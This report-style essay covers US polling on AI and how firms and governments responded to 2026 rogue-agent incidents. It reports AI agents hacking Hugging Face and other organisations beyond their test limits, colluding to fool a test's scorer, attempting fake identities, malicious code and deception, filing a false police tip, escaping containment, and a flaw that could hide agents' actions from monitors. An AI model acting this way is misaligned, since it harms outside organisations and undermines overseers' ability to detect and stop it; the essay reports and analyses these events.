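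Two other series are useful mainly as baselines. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but a yearly survey cannot separate the effect of one summer from everything else that happened. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg centre asked the same core questions twice in 2026. In February and March, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The second round ended on 19 July, too early to capture most of the reaction to the incidents (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A third round would be a good test of whether the incidents had a lasting effect.

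Opinion changed little in these polls, which is weak evidence against Slovic's argument that a small accident can cause great alarm. It is weak because the incidents had no identifiable victims, and because people who already thought AI might destroy humanity had little reason to change their minds when an agent hacked a company.

### Few people voted on AI

By the strictest measures, AI had very little salience in 2026, meaning that it weighed little in people's attention and votes. In early July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. Economic issues accounted for 29% of answers, and AI did not reach 4%. An NBC poll in October found that 3% of voters considered AI data centres the country's most important issue. After the November midterm elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what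 had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

The figures are much higher when people can choose several issues. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran (EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In exit polls, a majority of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Reason's *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that they were a major factor for over half of voters, but said they were not the most crucial issue.

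These results are compatible because a voter can call many issues "major" but rank only one first. The single-choice questions are better evidence of what decides elections. In Politico's poll, 17% of adults were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity, yet hardly anyone said AI had decided their vote. Some of the 17% may have seen no candidate who would do anything about the risk, but many probably did not hold the belief firmly enough to act on it.

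An issue that few voters put first can still influence politicians if almost all voters want the same thing. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters ranked AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician could therefore restrict AI companies without losing many votes, but might not gain many either. Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats.

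Local ballots are stronger evidence than any poll because the votes had consequences. On 3 November, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local measures. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals to support or ease construction. The political scientist Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results exaggerate how one-sided the country as a whole is.

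The votes are also weak evidence of whether people would accept shutting down AI services they already use. Mills describes focus groups in which Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, heard voters respond to the argument that data centres power GPS navigation and Netflix. They said those services already worked fine, so no more data centres were needed. These voters opposed new data centres but expected to keep the services they had, just as Germans who supported closing nuclear reactors expected to keep their electricity supply.

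Salience can change quickly. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues, and a year before the election data centres were barely a political issue. A deadly incident could raise the salience of rogue agents within days. The low salience of AI in November 2026 helps explain why politicians felt little pressure to act on the summer's incidents, but it is a poor guide to what voters would demand after a disaster.

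### How wording changes support for a pause

Between about a fifth and nearly two-thirds of Americans support stopping AI development, depending mostly on which alternatives the pollster offers. Advocacy groups produced both the lowest and the highest figures. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

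| Poll | Options offered | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Ban more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or set mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or two other options | 30% |
| Politico, reported by Landymore | Pause development, or continue because of the benefits | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or have no regulation | 63% |
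| Future of Life Institute | Support or oppose an immediate pause until AI is proved safe | Just under two-thirds |

The AI Policy Institute's two figures measure the same people's support for the same proposed ban. Support tripled when the only alternative was no regulation. Most of these voters seem to have wanted some control over AI and chose a ban when nothing milder was available. In Quinnipiac's poll, where slowing down was an option, 47% chose it and 30% chose stopping. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

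Questions that ask people to agree or disagree can also overstate support for a view, because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 60% did. In a second group, 57% agreed that social conditions were more to blame. When a third group had to choose between the two, only 46% blamed individuals.

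In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The second proposal resembles a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's systems, which only 21% preferred to mandatory standards. The ban's scope was different, but that does not fully explain the 61-point difference in support.

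Other surveys steer people with their examples. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. It is surprising that only 63% said yes, since respondents just had to believe that dangerous use was possible.

In the same survey, the Future of Life Institute described advanced AI at length and had people rate its possible benefits and dangers, including human extinction. The description was fairly balanced, and 83% saw curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI, more than saw any of the listed dangers as a good reason not to. Respondents could also support several policies at once, and nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development, which is not a pause. Briefing people first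 can be legitimate. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a University of Maryland project, also set out benefits and concerns before asking for opinions, to learn what people think once they have considered an issue. But such results do not show what the public thinks without a briefing.

How pollsters recruit respondents also affects the results. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys online, and found much less concern among voters under 35 (41%) than among those over 64 (73%). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that AP-NORC, which recruits a random sample of households, found more concern in September among people under 30 than among those over 60. The questions differed, but opt-in surveys are known to be unreliable for young adults. In one Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have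 a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

Support for safety rules remains high after all these checks. Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the issue and telephones a random sample, found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards and 9% opposed it. If the question inflated support by 14 points, as agree-or-disagree wording did in the crime experiment, 72% would still be in favour. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found lower support for mandatory standards, at 78%, even though the alternative in its question was no regulation.

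### Countries where people trust AI more

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about its growing use. Half of Americans and half of Italians were mainly concerned, compared with a median of 34% across all 25 countries and only 16% in South Korea. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese and Indonesian samples were more urban and educated than those countries as a whole, which probably exaggerated the difference.

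All these surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so they can't show whether news of rogue agents spread fear abroad, but their results make it risky to apply American polls to other countries. If an agent copied itself onto servers in several countries, governments would have to act together, and some would face much less public alarm than others.

A population that trusts AI may still accept strong action against it. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. People who trust their government may be more willing to accept a shutdown it orders, even if they are less afraid of the agent. A study of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, also published in 2025, found that people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich ones, yet 70% of people across all the countries thought AI needed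 regulation.

British opinion looks closer to American opinion. In a January 2025 poll commissioned by ControlAI, a campaign group, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported banning the development of AI smarter than humans. Like other advocates' surveys, the poll has the weakness that it did not make people choose between a ban and a milder rule.

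### What people would give up

Few polls mention any drawback of controlling AI, and respondents may not see those they do mention as drawbacks. Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the same sample, 77% wanted development to slow or stop, so for most of them a slowdown was another reason to say yes. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad.

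Falling behind other countries is a more serious objection, and President Trump has used it to argue against a slowdown. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to keep its lead. AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal separately, and about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Both results suggest that most Americans would accept losing some ground, but neither pollster told respondents how much, or what losing it might mean for the country's security or their own income.

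Many people may even expect restrictions, such as a pause in development, to protect jobs. In March, 70% told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 65% expected fewer jobs. Suddenly losing AI tools that a business already relies on could also put its employees out of work, but none of these polls asked about that.

People use AI more each year, so they have more to lose from a shutdown. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they had used AI to research something rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who expected more harm than good rose by almost as much. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38%, and daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%.

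Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people calmer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also far more excited about it (44% against 12%). People can therefore fear AI in general and still object when a particular service disappears. When Quinnipiac asked how people would want their medical scans read if AI were proved more accurate than a human, 81% wanted both AI and a human, and only 14% wanted a human alone. A shutdown that stopped hospitals from using such a tool would remove something most people would want.

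In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% agreed that powerful AI should have an off switch, but this does not show when they would want it used. The institute did not specify how the switch would work, who would control it or which services would stop. The questions about pausing AI concern future development, and such a pause would leave existing products running.

The climate polls showed that many people who accept that a danger is real will not pay even a dollar a month to reduce it. A comparable question about rogue agents might ask whether people would support switching off a cloud provider for a week, with no online banking and delayed hospital appointments, if experts saw a 5% chance that the agents would otherwise cause a disaster. Pollsters could tell half the sample that the chance was 50%, to see whether the answer changed. A government can point to broad public support for safety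 standards, testing and slower development, but without such questions it would have to guess how long voters would tolerate a shutdown.

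## How companies and governments responded to the rogue-agent incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026, companies and governments had to deal with agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Pollsters can only ask people about imagined emergencies, so these incidents are the nearest thing so far to a field test of whether a worried society does too much or too little. The companies interrupted training, delayed products and spent more on monitoring, while governments mostly held inquiries and negotiated voluntary commitments. Nobody seems to have shut down an AI service that the public was using.

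### What the agents did

On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can turn software flaws into attacks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer.

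Hugging Face said the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to Paubox, an email security company. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site. OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also got into four accounts on other services.

From 25 to 28 July, agents overstepped their instructions again during tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute identified 19 actions beyond the limits of its tests, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the software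 developer Willison (2026), these attempts were unsuccessful and the institute knew of no real-world harm. But the institute had never before seen such severe, unprompted deception of a real person, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The other companies found similar cases when they looked. During security tests, Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations, Google's Gemini three and a Meta model one, according to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. Anthropic later found a fourth organisation that its models had hacked.

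Other incidents involved a German wiki and several government websites. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for health-spending statistics, but it reached only aggregate data. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, reported failed attacks on the US Education Department and Canada's national archives. It thought OpenAI's agents were behind the American attack but was less sure about the Canadian one. In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam and never reached a detective.

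By 2 October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The damage was probably less severe than one would guess from that number. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reported that Hugging Face was still the most severe case OpenAI had identified, and that some of the others involved agents using the internet in ways OpenAI had not intended. None of the known incidents injured anyone, and the largest losses were probably the hours people spent investigating.

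### How long it took to tell the public

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an internal alert prompted OpenAI to look at its own systems. It found evidence against its agents on 20 July and admitted responsibility a day later.

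| Incident | When agents acted | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Peak on 11–13 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| British government tests | 25–28 July | 4 August | AI Security Institute |
| Three companies hacked by Gemini | May | 18 September | Google, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Australian health statistics | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
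| Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI model contacting an outside chatbot | 20 September | 25 or 26 September | OpenAI |

The delays range from a few days to about four months. Each includes both the time a company took to notice an incident and the time it then took to tell anyone, and outsiders can rarely separate the two. OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face, but admitted it soon after finding out. In the Australian case, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, and made it public himself after a phone call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

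Companies' reviews of their own records could be slow and could miss incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other laboratories to review their records as Anthropic had done, but the company's search of 141,000 transcripts had missed a fourth case. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. OpenAI had to examine about 50 petabytes of data, which it expected to take months.

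This is still more openness than companies usually show. Richards and colleagues found very few voluntary statements in the AI Incident Database, whereas in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their own failures. Google's disclosure came four months late and only after a newspaper had asked, which is a reason to doubt that the openness was general.

### Pauses, delays and who paid for them

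OpenAI's first measures slowed its research. After the attack, it stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it deactivated the unreleased prototype that had led the attack. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow the model's development and release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

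On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also moving resources into safety. The pause was limited, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out, and it did not affect products already on sale.

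Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It revealed this at the end of August, after saying on 14 August that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed its own safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It also suspended outside security tests of unreleased models and later resumed them under stricter rules (ITPro, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*). Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but Nolan notes that the transfers began in April, so not all of them were a response to the incidents.

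Neither company has published how much money the pauses cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and said its new monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on computing for monitored work would spend about $200 million more on monitoring. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the expense directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Customers may still have waited longer for new models.

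Customers did notice one restriction, but it had a different cause. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month service, though existing subscribers kept their service. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, attributed this to a shortage of computing power caused by demand for Astra. OpenAI had slowed Astra's release on 7 August, but by September the model was on sale and so popular that OpenAI was rationing access to it.

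### The second escape

An incident on September 20 tested the August safeguards. An OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

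Detection time had fallen from about a week in July to a quarter of an hour, but stopping the agent had not improved as much. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause activity suspected of breaching a critical security boundary if they cannot dismiss the suspicion within 30 minutes. An agent that can do serious damage in an afternoon would have had plenty of time to do it.

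OpenAI responded more broadly this time. It suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one. Before resuming on 1 October, it set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found flaws it had not known about. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, so the work also benefited people outside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

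The pause lasted 11 days. On 28 September OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world, behind a model Anthropic had released a week earlier. Neither company had therefore lost its place at the front of the industry by pausing.

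### Letting outsiders in

Companies have a reason to be lenient when they investigate themselves, and both OpenAI and Anthropic brought in METR. Its access was limited at first. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of events and had to let the company remove confidential material, though they said they had noted any important removals. Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement that gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who could share confidential information.

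METR wanted more access, The Decoder reported, because investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data to understand why agents misbehave. The companies moved some way towards this in the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees' and could not veto their reports. In mid-November OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would each place assessors inside the company. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and can redact confidential information.

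Reuters reported in October that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot outside review earlier in the year, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

### Leaders who asked to be slowed down

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Amodei also called for slower development so that safeguards could catch up, and Sam Altman supported the idea. In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might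 coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, Siddiqui reported.

The under-response thesis does not predict this, since it holds that such companies will resist containment. The companies may have been sincere. They also had commercial reasons to worry about safety, since both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and a serious accident could ruin the sale. A company also loses much less from a shared slowdown than from pausing alone, because its rivals cannot overtake it.

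Each company that paused decided for itself when to stop, what the pause would cover and when it was safe to continue, so none of the pauses was the kind the letter requested. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI itself argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

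On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, arguing that their leaders' public support for a joint slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

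In a second lawsuit, filed in San Francisco on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sought to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the case rests on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A company might therefore be sued whether it slowed down with its rivals or carried on. As far as is publicly known, neither case had forced any company to change its plans by early December.

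### What governments did

President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would let other countries catch up. But before the incidents, his administration had tried, for national security reasons, to limit who could use the most capable hacking models (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

Congress was quicker to investigate the incidents than to pass laws about them. Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in August, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*, and by late September the Senate was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. American states and the European Union also opened inquiries, and Australia and Canada looked into incidents on their own websites. An inquiry can lead to rules or penalties, but until then it places almost no burden on the public.

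The main American measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, more than six months after the attack.

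An executive order issued on the day of the accord directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The new name will not stop a rogue agent, and adopting it cannot have cost much.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three larger proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

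The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing what happened in July. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as in the attack on Hugging Face. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so they would not have applied until the middle of 2028 even if Congress had passed the bill that week.

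Axios reported that after a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Nobody yet knows how the channel would work under pressure, but it could help each government avoid mistaking a rogue agent for an attack by the other, the error that worried participants in RAND's exercise.

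### The case that people were panicking

The political writer Michael Lind and the journalists Reed Albergotti and Andrew Sharp saw panic or exaggeration in the reaction. Good evidence supports part of that view. The agents did little damage, and most of the serious incidents happened in security tests where developers had told models to hack things and switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test. According to Nolan, Redwood Research described this as score-seeking rather than a longer-term scheme, which fits poorly with stories about machines plotting against humanity.

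The incidents were also rare by some measures. Anthropic's four cases among 141,000 transcripts come to about one in 35,000. Better isolation and monitoring can deal with many such incidents, as with ordinary security lapses, and OpenAI and Anthropic made such improvements within weeks.

Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. That suspicion is more plausible about the tone of some announcements than about the events themselves. Companies preparing to sell shares might gain from seeming both powerful and responsible, but Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew about it, the British institute reported its own case, and Google commented only after a journalist asked. A company would also be unlikely to stage a stunt that led to a Senate investigation and a reprimand from Australia's prime minister.

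The low rate of incidents, one in 35,000 tests, is less reassuring than it seems, because a company that ran a million similar tests a year would have about 28 incidents. The rate also depends heavily on how much opportunity an agent has to overstep. In the British tests, where the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, agents overstepped in 8% of runs.

### The case that people were complacent

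Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, was among those who saw complacency instead. On this view, the damage was small partly by luck. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company for days without their developer knowing, and Forlini points out that the next target might be a bank or a hospital. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in, though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

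The failures were also too widespread to blame on one careless team. Four companies and a government institute lost control of agents in tests. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that laboratory researchers had found the problem more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought. Better security may not be enough as agents improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. A second escape at OpenAI, a month after the company announced tighter controls, supports that assessment.

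One of the attack's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot, an alarming event short of catastrophe that could prompt stronger precautions, and that it might be the last. If later agents are better at hiding, developers may not see another failure that is so large and easy to reconstruct but does so little harm. Yet the companies resumed training within weeks and released stronger models within months, and no government had required them to do anything differently.

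The weakest point in this argument is the assumption that continued development proves complacency. Companies could reasonably continue if they had fixed the faults. OpenAI's record only partly supports that defence, since its fixes allowed the company to notice an escape in 15 minutes but not to stop it promptly.

The two readings can both be right. Headlines about machines running amok can exaggerate what happened while the practical response remains too weak, and alarm in newspapers counts as an over-response only if somebody acts on it.

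### The size of the response

Companies bore almost all the measurable cost. Whether they overpaid depends on how much worse a future incident could be. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pauses, delays and new controls cost $2 billion and halve the chance of another serious incident. If that incident would do $50 million of damage, the measures save at most $25 million on average and are a waste. If it would do $100 billion, they are worth their cost as long as the chance of an incident without them is above 4%. July's damage was closer to the low figure, but the agents' skill and persistence are evidence that the high one is possible.

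Mengesha argues that companies have reason to leave precautions to others, which also makes it less likely that they did too much. But OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reputational reasons to be careful in 2026, which may explain why they took as many precautions as they did.

Governments imposed hardly any costs. They were right not to take severe measures such as closing data centres, because the agents had stopped and a shutdown would have disrupted millions of people for little benefit. Their failure to require cheap measures is harder to defend. If compulsory audits and prompt incident reporting cost $200 million a year and reduced the risk of a $100 billion incident by a tenth, they would be worth having if such an incident would otherwise happen more than once every 50 years. The accord will provide some of the auditing, but it is voluntary, so a company can withdraw when it becomes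 inconvenient.

### Speed and target

The companies' record on speed is mixed. OpenAI restricted its research computers immediately after discovering the attack in July, so the only large delay in restricting them came before it knew. Notifying other victims took much longer. An organisation that learns in September about an intrusion in June has gone three months without knowing it should change its passwords or look for further damage. Even if OpenAI needed months to search 50 petabytes, the search could have started before the attack on Hugging Face made it unavoidable.

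Governments responded even more slowly, although ten weeks is quick for an agreement between a president and an industry. The bills would have come much too late to help with the incidents that prompted them, but they could still be in time for a worse one, which is a better way to judge them.

The companies mostly addressed the right problems. Their new controls dealt with missing monitoring and open routes to the internet, two of the weaknesses that IST had identified. Leaving ChatGPT and Claude running was also sensible, because the worst incidents came from internal tests rather than from products with their normal safeguards.

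But measures inside each company can miss weaknesses that companies share. The same testing firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models hacked outsiders. An Irregular spokesperson told the Associated Press that the Meta episode involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a mistake in an outside firm's test environment for the company's July cases. Anthropic tightened its rules for outside testers, but those rules protect only its own tests. Common standards for testing firms would have been cheap and covered every company's tests.

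The local restrictions on data centres that voters approved in November would not have stopped any of the known incidents. They count as a misdirected response only to the extent that fear of rogue agents motivated voters, and it probably didn't motivate them much.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, suggested a more drastic response. A TechSpot headline summarised him as saying that laboratories unable to control their systems should shut down. No government adopted the idea. To the extent that the incidents test the two predictions, they provide no example of public fear forcing an excessive shutdown, but a fairly good example of governments leaving cheap precautions to the companies.

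### Why the test was an easy one

Nobody had to shut down a service that people needed in order to stop a rogue agent. In the main incidents, the developer or tester ran the agents on computers it controlled and could end the run once it noticed the problem. Revoking access and isolating systems, the least disruptive class of containment in Gruetzemacher's scheme, was enough. The incidents therefore provide almost no evidence about whether officials would close a cloud region to stop an agent that had copied itself there.

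Because the damage was small, the public also had no victims to identify with. The cases of child abduction suggest that having such victims makes a large difference. If a patient had died because an agent disabled a hospital's computers, that death would have moved the public more than a list of 100 notified organisations, and politicians who could safely wait in 2026 might have acted within days.

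Members of the US Congress spent much of the period campaigning for the elections on 3 November, so they had less time to negotiate complicated bills. The election could also have encouraged them to act, since candidates look for popular causes, but few voters ranked AI as their top issue. Congress had been back for only a month when Transformer reviewed the three proposals, and it is too early to count them as failures.

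Rivalry with China made any compulsory slowdown harder. A government that believes its rival would use a slowdown to overtake it may accept risks from its own agents that it would otherwise refuse, and Trump's objection followed this reasoning. The same rivalry gave both countries a reason to set up a channel for discussing incidents, because neither wants to start a conflict over an agent that nobody sent. The events of 2026 don't show whether the rivalry would still prevent a pause after a disaster in both countries.

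## Forecasts and crisis exercises about a more serious incident

The rogue agents of 2026 injured nobody, so predictions about a deadly incident rely on historical analogies and on exercises in which people play officials in an invented emergency. Some writers expect a disaster to nearly halt AI research, while others expect confusion, misplaced blame and a rush to build more AI.

### Whether a disaster would halt AI research

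The pseudonymous writer lc (2022) predicted that AI research would nearly shut down if the public could blame a big technology company for millions of deaths. The post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. It answered people who thought COVID-19 had disproved this, since it killed millions and governments still neglected pandemics. lc replied that a pandemic seems natural and leaves only dull institutional failures to blame, while a reactor accident or an AI disaster gives the public, the press and politicians an industry to punish.

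The main example in lc's post was Three Mile Island, which lc said had made new American reactors hopelessly uneconomic. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident, which weakens the example. Germany's response to Fukushima would have been a better one. lc also compared an AI disaster to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and expected new security agencies and "a war in the wrong country". But Congress also approved a $15 billion rescue for the airlines within two weeks of those attacks. An AI company that had caused deaths would get less sympathy than the airlines did, though a government might still protect the rest of the industry.

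Replies to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* raised other differences between reactors and pandemics. The United States can prevent meltdowns on its own soil whatever other countries do, but a rogue agent abroad can reach American computers, so a strong response to AI is less likely to work. But it would be easier to pass than public spending, because it would consist of rules that slow the industry's growth, and voters don't notice growth that never happens. One person who replied expected strict regulation after a large disaster but not after a small one, and thought small disasters were more likely. The events of 2026 have fit that prediction so far.

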